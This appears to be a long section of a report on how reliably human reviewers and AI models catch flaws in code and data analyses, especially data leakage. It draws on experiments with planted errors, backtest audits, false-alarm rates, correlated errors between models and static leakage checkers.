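Of the 80 people who reviewed code containing an SQL injection flaw, 52 (65 percent) found it. Only 14 of the 66 (21 percent) who reviewed code containing an unchecked number found that flaw. About half of each group found an ordinary bug that the researchers had planted in the same code, so lack of effort doesn't explain the difference. Both flaws have the same cause and much the same remedy, but reviewers could recognise the SQL injection from its pattern, whereas they had to imagine somebody entering a negative number to find the other flaw.

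Braz and colleagues then told the participants who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. On a second look, 13 of 28 found the SQL injection and 7 of 52 found the unchecked number, but the other 60 participants missed the flaw again.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested the effect of telling reviewers to look for security problems before they began. The new code contained two flaws. It wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The 150 participants received one of four sets of instructions:

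| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| Look for them using a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| Look for them using a 7-item checklist made for this code | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

A one-sentence instruction raised detection of the logged password from 3 to 46 percent. Neither checklist added a significant improvement, even though the shorter one contained only items relevant to the code. Most of the reviewers who still missed the use of MD5 after the instruction put it down to a lack of knowledge or experience, which a reminder doesn't supply.

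The experiment had no clean controls, so it cannot show whether the instruction also raised the false positive rate. The results are also about security, so nobody knows whether an instruction to look for leakage would work as well. Such an instruction seems likely to help with leaks with a familiar form, such as calling `fit_transform` before splitting the data. Leaks that depend on what a column means are more like the unchecked number.

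### Reviewing one leaking line

Suppose a bank wants to predict, when somebody applies for a loan, whether that person will default. The existing model uses income and the size of the loan, and a colleague proposes this change:

```diff
- features = ["income", "loan_amount"]
+ features = ["income", "loan_amount", "credit_score"]
  X = customers[features]
```

In this invented example, the bank knows an applicant's credit score on the day of the application, and the score is an obvious predictor of default. But the `customers` table holds only the latest score, which the bank updates every month. People who defaulted in 2024 have low scores in the table today partly because they defaulted, so the new line lets the model use a consequence of the default to predict it.

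To find the leak, a reviewer has to understand what the line does to the model, which takes far more work than reading it. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough indication of how much of a review goes into understanding. Some developers in the study were given a list of every problem planted in a program. They took about as long as those who started with nothing, because they still had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. In the loan example, a reviewer could read the new line in five seconds but might need an hour to trace the score back to its source.

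The source is not in the diff, the display of changed lines that reviewers normally see. The monthly update might be a line such as `customers["credit_score"] = latest_scores` in a script that nobody has touched for years. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected bugs from open-source projects and from one large company. The company's code had far more bugs that a reviewer could not infer from the diff alone. Many organisations' analysis code is probably similar, because it depends on tables that other teams maintain.

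The leak is harder to find in a large change. Aurigemma and Panko cite research on software inspection in which people could examine 100 to 200 lines an hour, and the share of errors they found fell rapidly when they went faster. Fagan's inspection method, developed at IBM, limits meetings to about two hours. If an agent delivers the loan model as a new pipeline of 1,200 lines, reading it at that speed would take six to twelve hours, spread over several days. A reviewer with only an hour will skim, and a name like `credit_score` is easy to skim past. Yang and colleagues cite large studies in which bigger changes received a lower proportion of useful comments.

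Finally, a reviewer who doesn't know how the bank maintains its data cannot tell that the score is too recent. A loan officer who can't program but has watched scores change every month might see the problem at once, while an excellent programmer from outside the bank might read the line carefully and approve it. Aurigemma and Panko report that the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers ran into legal trouble when opponents found errors in the models behind its environmental projects. The Corps now requires experts in the subject and experts in the software to inspect each new model together, which takes a few hundred hours.

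Few analyses justify that expense, but even a reviewer who knows nothing about banking can ask what each column contained on the day of the forecast and how the author knows. If the author can't answer, the column needs checking.

### How analysts check an AI's analysis

Coding agents have increased the amount of code people have to review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects in AI research and development. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the amount of code regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183 percent, while reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. Reviewers may have commented less because the code was cleaner, but it seems at least as likely that they read it less carefully.

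About 80 percent of changes without signs of AI use received a formal review from another person. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with such signs, though this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For the most automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the rate was below 30 percent. Scientific referees may not read a paper's code even when they have it. One of the experts in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code in which an AI reviewer had found a serious problem.

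In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 employees of a large software company, all with data-analysis experience, check the work of an OpenAI assistant. The participants could see the assistant's explanation, its code and every intermediate table. All the code had run, but most of the analyses were wrong. In one, the assistant had to list the five top-rated products by Nivea and left out those sold as "Nivea Men". In another, it treated a column that marked the year 2021 as a hotel's ranking in that year.

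The participants carried out 52 checks, 39 of them on analyses with an error. In 41 of the 52, they began by reading the assistant's explanation or code to see what it had done. They usually looked at the data only after something had made them suspicious. This order works when the procedure contains a visible mistake, but less well when each step sounds sensible, because the analyst may then never look at the data.

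Some participants found the assistant's procedure reassuring. One said the steps were exactly what they would have done. Another used the original data and the assistant's explanation and code to predict what the result should look like, then accepted a wrong answer because it matched. This check was not independent, because the prediction was based partly on the assistant's own work.

An assistant that added the credit score to the loan model might explain that credit scores predict default. The explanation would be true and match the code, but starting from the data would be more useful here. For a few customers who had defaulted, an analyst could compare the score in the table with the one on their original application forms.

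Reviewers can sometimes spot an error from the output. One participant became suspicious of a list of Bollywood films because it included *Jurassic World*. Noticing such clues requires knowledge of the subject, and few people could tell from a column of credit scores that the numbers are two years too recent.

Gu and colleagues wanted to describe how people check AI-assisted analyses, and their study doesn't provide a reliable detection rate. Participants noticed at least one possible problem in 34 of the 52 checks, but that count can include suspicions about correct analyses. Participants were also probably more alert than usual, because the researchers had warned them that the assistant might be wrong and had begun with a practice task that contained an error.

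### When an AI reviews the code first

An AI review can change where people look without helping them find more of the serious problems. In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, 29 developers, nearly all of them working professionals, did 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs, from duplicated code to logical errors. The developers started a third of the reviews with no prior review, a third with a review by GPT-4, and a third with the complete list of planted problems, which the researchers presented as AI-generated.

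| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews mentioned 42 percent of the planted problems on average. The developers who started from these reviews kept most of GPT-4's comments and found few of the planted problems it had missed, so they reported about as many planted problems as the unaided developers did. The extra problems they reported were mostly minor. These developers also concentrated on the lines that GPT-4 had commented on, while unaided reviewers spread their attention more widely. The AI reviews did not save time or make the developers more confident.

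With 24 reviews in each group, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. The published estimate is consistent with the AI review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted problem. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a model that found more problems would give human reviewers a better starting point. The results for the complete list suggest that they would accept its findings, since they usually kept every item. But every item on that list was correct, so the experiment didn't test how well they would reject false ones.

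Reviewers' tendency to focus on the AI's comments may matter more as the models improve. If an AI reviewer finds nearly all the coding mistakes but has no information about when the bank updates its scores, its review will direct people to the coding mistakes. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the human reviewer has submitted their own comments. This would keep the human review independent, but it would not save the reviewer any time.

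Other evidence suggests that AI help can add to a reviewer's work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which an AI turned reviewers' comments into proposed corrections. Reviewers who saw these corrections took longer, because they felt responsible for checking them too. Hiding the corrections from reviewers by default removed the delay. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 changes at a company where developers acted on many automated comments, but changes took longer to complete on average.

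None of these experiments planted a leak in AI-written analysis code and counted how many people found it, so there is no measured detection rate for the case that matters most here. The nearest recent work, such as the controlled experiment in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), covers other kinds of code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists controlled studies of how AI-written changes affect reviewers' attention and fatigue as future research. Any estimate of how much leakage human reviewers miss therefore has to rely on data from spreadsheets and ordinary software.

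### How many errors remain after review

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 pipelines, of which 40 are flawed. The reviewer has a recall of 60 percent, as in the spreadsheet experiments, and a false positive rate of 20 percent, which is an assumption. The numbers approved are:

```text
flawed pipelines approved = 40 × (1 − 0.60) = 16
sound pipelines approved  = 60 × (1 − 0.20) = 48
```

Of the 64 approved pipelines, 16 are still flawed. That is 25 percent, down from 40 percent before review, but still too many for a user to treat approval as proof that a pipeline is sound. The reviewer also rejected 12 sound pipelines along with the 24 flawed ones.

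A recall of 60 percent may be too high. Panko's 2016 review puts the detection rate for one person inspecting software at 20 to 40 percent, while the earlier *Thinking is Bad* (2008) puts it at 40 to 60 percent. With a recall of 30 percent, 28 of the 76 approved pipelines, or 37 percent, would be flawed.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two miss the same flaws. Suppose each reviewer misses 40 percent of flawed pipelines, and a pipeline needs approval from both. If they miss flaws independently, each flawed pipeline has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent chance of getting through, so an average of 6.4 out of 40 do. If they miss exactly the same ones, 16 out of 40 get through.

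In practice, some flaws are harder for every reviewer to find. Suppose each reviewer finds 95 percent of the flaws in 20 of the pipelines and 25 percent in the other 20. The average is still 60 percent, but most of the flaws left for the second reviewer are hard to find, and an average of 11.3 flawed pipelines remain after both reviews.

| | Flawed pipelines approved | Sound pipelines approved | Share of approved pipelines that are flawed |
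|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 16 | 48 | 25% |
| Two reviewers who miss flaws independently | 6.4 | 38.4 | 14% |
| Two reviewers, with 20 easy and 20 hard flaws | 11.3 | 38.4 | 23% |
| Two reviewers who miss the same flaws | 16 | 38.4 | 29% |

In the last row, adding the second reviewer increases the share of approved pipelines that are flawed, because this reviewer catches no additional flaws but rejects some sound pipelines.

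In two experiments, teams of three found more errors than individuals did, but fewer than expected if each member had missed errors independently. In Panko's 1999 experiment, individuals found 63 percent of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams found 83 percent after pooling their results, compared with 95 percent if their misses had been independent. In a software experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono, individuals found 23 percent and the average team found 44 percent, compared with 54 percent if their misses had been independent. These comparisons are approximate because the teams also met to discuss the material, but in both experiments the members seem to have missed some of the same errors.

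If one programmer misses the leak in the loan model, a second may well miss it too, because programmers who don't know that the bank overwrites its credit scores will approve the line. Replacing one of them with somebody who knows the data would help more than adding a third programmer.

Telling the first reviewer what to look for could also help more than adding a second reviewer. In *Less is More*, 3 percent of reviewers found the logged password without being told to consider security, and 46 percent did when told to. If the 40 flawed pipelines were equally hard to spot, one uninstructed reviewer would approve 38.8 of them on average. Adding a second uninstructed reviewer would only reduce this to 37.6, even if the two reviewers' misses were independent, while instructing the first would reduce it to 21.6. The 3 percent is one reviewer out of 33, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.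 The instruction might also cause more false alarms. If it doubled the false positive rate to 40 percent, the reviewer would reject 12 more sound pipelines, but the flawed share of approved pipelines would still fall from 45 to 38 percent.

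## AI models as reviewers of methods and code

An AI model can review an analysis within minutes for a few dollars, and with good instructions it can find every flaw in a test set, but it may also report flaws in most of the analyses that have none. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 backtests with one flaw each and matched every one with a clean control that had the same strategy, dates and coding style. When DeepSeek V4 Flash audited the code without a list of possible flaws, it found 35 of the 48 flaws and wrongly reported flaws in 45 of the 48 clean controls.

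### A safeguard mistaken for a flaw

The backtests cover eight kinds of flaw, with six examples of each. They include look-ahead bias, survivorship bias, overlapping labels, preprocessing on the full sample, and unrealistic trading prices or costs. The clean controls contain the precautions a careful analyst would take. In simplified form, one pair looks like this:

```python
# clean control
labels = forward_labels(prices, non_overlap=True)
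split = PurgedSplit(embargo="21d")
signal = build_signal(prices).shift(1)

# flawed version of the same strategy
future = close.pct_change().shift(-1)    # tomorrow's return
signal = future > 0                      # decides today's trade
```

DeepSeek correctly reported look-ahead bias in the flawed version. In the clean version, it reported data leakage and cited the lines that create the labels and split the data. Those lines prevent leakage, because the labels don't overlap and the split uses purging and an embargo. In another clean control, the audit reported unrealistic costs and cited the line that sets a realistic cost.

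Most of the false alarms followed this pattern. They are hard to dismiss at a glance because the vocabulary is right and the line they cite does concern leakage or costs. Someone who had only the clean backtest might well think the objection was correct.

### What the instructions change

Ulesov and colleagues then gave DeepSeek a list of the eight kinds of flaw. In another version of the prompt, they also told it that clean backtests were common, and they tried this version on three other models. The table shows the results for code.

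| Model | Instructions | Flaws found | Clean controls accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No list | 35 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | List of flaws | 48 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | List, and clean items are common | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | List, and clean items are common | 42 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | List, and clean items are common | 48 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
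| GPT-4o mini | List, and clean items are common | 48 of 48 | 38 of 48 |

With the last prompt, three of the four models found every flaw, so they would have looked equally good in a test without clean controls. But GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 79 percent of the clean backtests as flawed, while DeepSeek flagged none. DeepSeek's result is based on only 48 clean backtests, so it is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 7 percent.

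Without the list, DeepSeek found all the cases of look-ahead bias and survivorship bias but only one of the six cases of preprocessing on the full sample. When it read descriptions of the backtests instead of code, it found none of those six. Preprocessing on the full sample is also the mistake in the noise example, where the analyst selected columns before splitting the data. A single line such as `X = (X - X.mean()) / X.std()` before the split is enough to cause it. With the list, DeepSeek found all six cases, so it could detect the flaw but usually missed it unprompted. Similarly, the developers overlooked a logged password until somebody mentioned security.

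Prompting DeepSeek to be more suspicious did not improve its reviews. In a further test with the last prompt, Ulesov and colleagues changed only the role they assigned to it. DeepSeek flagged none of the clean controls as flawed when it was an "auditor", but flagged five as a "skeptical reviewer" and six as a "risk manager". As a risk manager, it also missed two flaws. It reported only slightly lower confidence in the roles that produced more false alarms, so its confidence was not a useful guide to its accuracy.

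The best result depends on conditions that real reviews may not offer. The prompt contained a list of all the flaws and a true statement that clean items were common (half were). Nobody has tested whether the same prompt would make a model overlook an unlisted flaw, or approve too much when most of the work is bad. The backtests were also synthetic, the models were small or cheap, and each made a single pass without running anything. The researchers prepared 16 items for human reviewers but did not complete that test, so the results don't show whether people would do better.

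### Choosing between two experiment designs

Models can also review an experiment's design before anyone writes code. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell a sound design from a flawed one. They collected experiments from papers at leading machine-learning conferences and had Claude Opus 4.6 describe each in about 1,000 words. The same model then planted a methodological flaw, usually by changing about 2 percent of the text. The main test used 1,858 pairs of original and flawed descriptions.

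The model under test reads both designs and must pick the sounder one. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and gets credit only if it is right both times, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9 percent. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6 percent on the pairs it answered, but it declined 7.8 percent of them.

These scores do not mean that the best models miss a fifth of all flaws. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models had solved in both orders, so the remaining set is harder than the original. Some of the remaining pairs also have no clear answer. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, one reviewer per pair, and judged whether the planted flaw was real and serious. The researchers estimate from these verdicts that 86 percent of the pairs are valid (95 percent interval 81 to 91). Only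 66 percent of the reviewed pairs that three strong models had all failed were valid, so some of the models' apparent mistakes are faults in the test.

Ordinary reviewing is also harder because a reviewer rarely has a sound version to compare with. When Opus 5 scored each design separately from 0 to 100, it gave the sound design the higher score in 68.8 percent of pairs (chance is 50 percent). When comparing two designs directly, the strongest models chose correctly in 86 to 88 percent of individual presentations.

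The order in which the two designs were presented had a large effect on some models' choices. Opus 4.6, which had planted the flaws, chose the sound design in about 66 percent of presentations, but it did so in both orders for only 43 percent of the pairs. When a model was right in only one order, the sound design usually came first in that order. In 86 percent of these cases, the model's explanation for its correct choice identified the planted flaw exactly, yet the model preferred the flawed design in the other order. For one pair, a model called the exclusion of certain failures from a win rate a red flag in one order and praised the same exclusion in the other.

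Ebadian and colleagues also read the models' reasoning in cases where they chose wrongly. Models often treated a detailed or openly disclosed procedure as a rigorous one. One model's reasoning identified that the flawed design leaked some information about the answers, but the model still chose that design because the leak was disclosed, while the original left the procedure unspecified. Others accepted a flawed step because it was common practice. This weakness is worrying in a reviewer of AI-written plans, because a language model can easily write a plan that is detailed and conventional but incorrect.

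On a harder subset of 896 pairs, two models did better when the prompt stated that one design had a flaw, and better still when it named the type of flaw. This agrees with the backtest results. But only 2.8 percent of the flaws in the full set, about 52, are data leakage. The largest group, at 20.5 percent, is comparisons in which something besides the method under test also changes. The overall score therefore measures general methodological judgment and is weak evidence of how well models detect leakage.

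### Errors that nobody planted

Tests on real errors can check the results of tests on planted ones. In *Can AI do replications?*, the economist Michael Wiebe gave AI tools a published paper on inventors in which he had found ten problems. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 examined the paper and its code one result at a time, while refine.ink, a commercial service for reviewing papers, read the whole paper at once. Wiebe graded each answer from 0 to 10. Many of the ten problems combine related faults, so a middling grade often means the tool found only one of those faults.

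| Problem | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | refine.ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data not sorted by city before computing changes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Merges that can produce different data on each run | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Terms missing from a regression | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Values for other years taken from the wrong rows | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Gaps of two years only half filled | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong measure of cluster size, no adjustment for co-authors | 6 | 1 | 0 |
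| Average of all ten problems | 5.8 | 5.9 | 2.3 |

The two GPT models have almost the same average but often differ on a particular problem. The missing terms are an example. The paper asks whether the effect of cluster size (the number of inventors in the same city and field) differs between small and large clusters, which it sorts into four groups. In simplified form, the regression is:

```stata
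regress patents c.size#i.group            // wrong: all groups share one baseline
regress patents c.size#i.group i.group    // right: each group has its own baseline
```

GPT-5.4 caught this, and GPT-5.2 missed it despite having caught it in an earlier attempt. Repeating a review can therefore find more errors, even when the first report was clean. Taking the better of the two GPT grades for each problem gives an average of 7.2.

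Both models missed that the adjustment for co-authors cancels out when the code divides one adjusted variable by another. Each line looks sensible, and finding the mistake requires looking up how a separate file defines the two variables. A human reviewer of the bank's loan model would face the same difficulty with the credit score.

Wiebe chose the problems, wrote the prompt and did the grading, so the averages are one expert's estimate for one paper. In the prompt, Wiebe warned about panels with missing years, which is one of the faults, and GPT-5.2's responses then focused too heavily on code that fills some gaps but affects only one table. Refine.ink accepts no instructions and isn't designed to check code, which probably explains part of its low score. Wiebe tested only for missed errors and notes that the models could also be tested for false positives by giving them correct results.

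The same gap weakens an otherwise impressive result from Varga, who gave six models the drone-gesture paper, which reported about 99 percent accuracy. All six concluded that the test data were not independent of the training data, most plausibly because the same six people appeared in both. But Varga had asked them whether the procedure was "free from data leakage" and told them to examine the evaluation protocol, the learning curves and the table of errors. Varga also did not give them a similar paper with a sound split. If each model independently flagged 94 percent of sound papers, as DeepSeek did with clean backtests, all six would flag a sound paper 68 percent of the time. Their agreement on a specific and plausible cause is therefore better evidence than their unanimous verdict. This leak was also visible in the paper's text, whereas auditors of automated research papers often needed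 the logs and code.

Ordinary software provides a much larger set of real errors. To test code-review agents, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 past changes to open-source projects that had each introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The agents reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, mentioned the bug in its first five comments in 71.9 percent of cases, compared with 47.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, from earlier in 2026. The best agent's reviews each cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

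The agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6 percent of their runs and commented on it in 80.2 percent, but they diagnosed the bug correctly in only 56.2 percent. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. The comment about clustered standard errors in the earlier Stata script could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

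Agents' scores also fell by up to 25.5 percent on a large company's private code. Only 22.8 percent of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source projects.

Every change in this benchmark contained a known bug, so the benchmark measures recall but not false alarms. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, and at most a few could refer to the known bug. The others may have been useful, trivial or wrong.

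### The World Bank's review procedure

Before AI coding tools were available, a World Bank research team organised quarterly code reviews with about 15 participants, who had difficulty finding time for the reviews. Singh and colleagues describe how the team turned its checklists into a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent follows whenever a researcher requests a review. The skill contains more than 60 checks, and the agent writes its report in a fixed format.

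The review has two phases. In the first, the agent reads the code and documentation and lists each problem with its location and severity. For each one, it also states whether it could correct the problem itself, would need more information, or should leave the decision to the researcher, as it does with the choice of sample. In the second phase, the agent makes only the changes the researcher has approved, using version control so that they can be undone.

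Singh and colleagues tried the skill on a small invented project with the three Stata errors described earlier: the forced deletion of duplicates, the `m:m` merge, and standard errors that did not match the comment. The skill rated all three as high severity and cited the exact lines. It also found a hard-coded file path, which can stop a script from running on another computer.

A careful reader can find all of these in the text of the script. Other errors are visible only in the data, which the agent does not open in the first phase, and it doesn't run the code either. Suppose the script contains this line:

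```stata
regress income treated, vce(cluster village)
```

The command is correct, but if the survey recorded refusals to answer as an income of 999,996, as in the social-science study mentioned earlier, the estimate could be badly wrong. Running `summarize income` would show the suspicious maximum. An agent that only reads the script would have to find the refusal code in the documentation, if anyone had recorded it there. It can also object to an `m:m` merge on principle but cannot tell whether any village appears twice. The language-model judge in FINCOSMOS had a related limit, since none of its own vetoes involved recalculating a return.

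A review that runs the code can catch more. The workflow by Schwartz and colleagues repeats an article's calculations, compares the results with the published ones and tests how sensitive the results are to changes. But rerunning an analysis with leakage reproduces the inflated result, so the reviewer still has to question the method. Reviewing without opening the data also helps protect the confidential information about people that surveys often contain.

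The test of the World Bank's skill covered only a few errors, and the same team chose them and wrote the checks. It also gives no false positive rate. Long checklists can produce many false alarms even when each check is reliable. If 60 checks each had an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging sound code, 45 percent of flawless projects would get at least one false alarm.

### What false alarms cost

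Somebody has to investigate each alarm. If dismissing a false one took an hour, as tracing the bank's credit score might, reviewers would waste about 94 hours on every 100 sound backtests that DeepSeek audited without the list. With its second prompt, DeepSeek found every flaw but also flagged 21 percent of clean items, which would still be a burden where flaws are rare. If 10 of 100 backtests were flawed, it would raise 10 correct alarms and about 19 false ones.

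*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that in general programming, language models often rejected correct programs, and that asking for an explanation and a fix could make this worse. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models. With the original scoring, these models rejected 20.3 percent of the supposedly correct programs when asked to explain and fix, compared with an average of 60.7 percent in the original study.

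Farrag then discovered that one of the benchmarks had a silent error of its own. It stored its tests in functions that the verification code never called. An invented example shows the problem:

```python
def check():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2

# nothing calls check(), so any program passes
```

A wrong program could therefore keep the label "correct", and a model's rejection of it would count as a false alarm. Farrag audited the labels with stronger tests, then found defects in 79 more programs that had passed the audit. With corrected labels, the newer models rejected 5.9 percent of correct programs when they had to give an explanation and a fix, and 3.7 percent when they gave only a verdict. They accepted about 1 percent of faulty programs.

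These rates are far better than those in most of the backtest audits, but the tasks were short programs with written requirements. A reviewer can check such a program against its requirements, whereas a leaky analysis may fully satisfy the request. Rates also differ greatly between models on the same task. Farrag cites a study in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5 percent of the faulty designs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2 to 59 percent.

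False alarms can also introduce errors. Farrag's models proposed fixes for correct programs, and some of those fixes made the programs fail their tests. The safer backtest described earlier correctly uses `shift(-1)` to measure the return on a trade. A reviewer that treats every negative shift as look-ahead bias might change it to `shift(1)`. The code would still run, but it would score each trade on a price change from before the trade. An agent that applies review comments automatically could make this change without anyone seeing it, so a fix needs as much scrutiny as the code it replaces.

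### When similar models write and review

In a 2026 survey of engineers and engineering leaders, 47 percent said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI model's review of code adds little when a model from the same family wrote the code. Such models share much of their training, so the reviewer will tend to miss the errors the writer missed. If it always missed the same errors, its review would catch nothing new, and the same would be true of a human reviewer. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how often models miss the same errors.

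Models can find many of their own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of AI-written code that it had proved vulnerable to attack and asked the model that had written each one to review it. The models recognised the vulnerability in 70 cases (79 percent), so they had knowledge that they had not applied while writing the code. They were told to look for security problems, however, and might have found fewer if asked more generally to check an analysis. The 79 percent also doesn't show how often the models would have objected to secure code.

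Different models also appear to share errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance with three wrong options. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so two excellent models from different companies may be less independent than they seem. These were mostly multiple-choice questions, though, and code review may differ.

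Song tested AI reviews on 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors between them. Replacing one of the two with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7 percent. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer on this material rather than from mixing the models. Song also could not verify that all the records of the same-model reviews were unedited.

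Yang and colleagues also found no advantage from mixing models. They combined three reviews of the same change and counted the bugs caught in the first five comments of the combined review. Three reviews from GPT-5.6 Sol caught 60.8 percent of the bugs, while three from different models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, caught 59.8 percent. A single review caught 57.3 percent. All the reviewers read the same files, so some bugs were probably hard for every model.

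Starting a new session is an easier way to separate the reviewer from the writer. The World Bank's *AI 4 Coding*, a course for researchers, requires it because the original agent is "biased toward confirming its own work". The advice is sensible, but the measured benefit is small so far. Song's same-model reviews scored 28.6 in a fresh session and 27.1 in the original one, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines recall with the share of comments that were correct. The difference could be due to chance.

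None of these experiments had models review leaky analyses by their own family and by others, with clean controls for both. The existing evidence makes a second strong model worth trying on important work, but neither a second model nor a new session provides missing facts. The World Bank's course also tells users to include summary statistics from the data in the second session. These would reveal an income of 999,996, but in the loan example the average credit score would not show that the scores were too recent.

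## Programs that check for leakage and look-ahead

A conventional checking program always returns the same result for the same code, while an AI reviewer's findings can change with the prompt. The short pipeline below has three faults that a conventional checker could find. The pipeline keeps 25 columns, trains two models and prints the better score.

```python
X = SelectKBest(k=25).fit_transform(X0, y)                  # 1
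X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)   # 2
lr = LogisticRegression().fit(X_train, y_train)             # 3
rf = RandomForestClassifier().fit(X, y)                     # 4
lr_score = lr.score(X_test, y_test)                         # 5
rf_score = rf.score(X_test, y_test)                         # 6
print(max(lr_score, rf_score))                              # 7
```

The code runs without a warning, even though line 1 uses the test rows to choose the columns, line 4 trains the random forest on every row, and line 7 picks the winner by its test score.

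### Tracing data through the code

Static analysis examines code without running it. For *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang and colleagues built a static checker that follows a script's data from loading to model training or testing. They first labelled functions in common Python libraries by whether they treat each row of a table separately, as when filling gaps with a fixed value, or combine many rows, as when computing a mean or selecting columns. Only functions that combine rows can carry information from test rows to training rows.

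The checker then finds each call that trains or tests a model and traces its data backwards. In the pipeline above, it should report three types of leakage:

- Preprocessing leakage: `lr` trains on `X_train`, which depends on the column selection in line 1, and that step also used the rows that became `X_test`.
- Overlap leakage: `rf` trains on `X`, which contains `X_test`.
- Multi-test leakage: lines 5 and 6 score two models on the same data, and the script has no other data for a final test.

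The checker can't distinguish validation data from test data, so it treats any data scored more than once as validation data. It will therefore also flag a notebook whose author uses it to compare models and runs the final test elsewhere.

To measure accuracy, Yang and colleagues labelled 100 notebooks by hand. The checker could process 94 of them, and it was right in 262 of 282 judgments (three per notebook), or 92.9 percent. But only 59 of the 282 were leaks, so a program that never reported a leak would have scored 79 percent. A more informative result is that the checker found 40 of the 59 leaks (68 percent recall) with one false alarm. The true recall may be lower, because a second expert looked only at notebooks where the checker and the first labeller disagreed, so leaks that both missed were not counted.

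Yang and colleagues then ran the checker on 107,603 notebooks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It flagged 29.6 percent of them.

| Notebooks | Number | Preprocessing | Overlap | Multi-test | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from GitHub | 107,603 | 12.3% | 6.5% | 18.5% | 29.6% |
| Popular ones | 920 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| Tutorials | 1,157 | 3.9% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 16.2% |
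| Homework and assignments | 7,576 | 13.9% | 7.4% | 22.0% | 33.0% |

The notebooks come from projects created in September 2021, before ChatGPT, so these rates mostly describe code written by people. The true share with leakage is probably higher than 29.6 percent, because the checker misses some leaks and the share was 40 percent in the sample labelled by hand. The share with a seriously wrong result is probably much lower, because accuracy often barely changed in the notebooks the researchers tried to correct.

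The leaks were also hard to spot by reading. On average, 293 lines separated the step that caused a preprocessing leak from where the notebook used the training data. The checker took about three seconds per notebook.

Yang and colleagues left out leaks that depend on what the data mean, such as a column that reveals the outcome or a random split of a time series. Their checker also does not track data after a script saves it to a file and reloads it.

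Later tools mostly made this kind of analysis easier to use. *LeakageDetector* (2025) built it into PyCharm, a Python editor, and added automatic corrections. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) brought it to notebooks in another editor, VS Code, and refined the corrections, but did not measure detection accuracy again. For overlap leakage, the correction replaces `X` with `X_train`. For multi-test leakage, it inserts a call to `load_test_data()`, a placeholder for new test data that the user may not have.

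Alturayeif and Hassine (2025), in *Data leakage detection in machine learning code*, describe a static checker by Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban that found 30 real leaks in about 2,000 notebooks. Its precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, was 94 percent. Alturayeif and Hassine trained their own models to recognise leaky code from labelled examples. The best model had an F-2 score of 0.72 out of 1. This score combines precision and recall, with more weight on recall.

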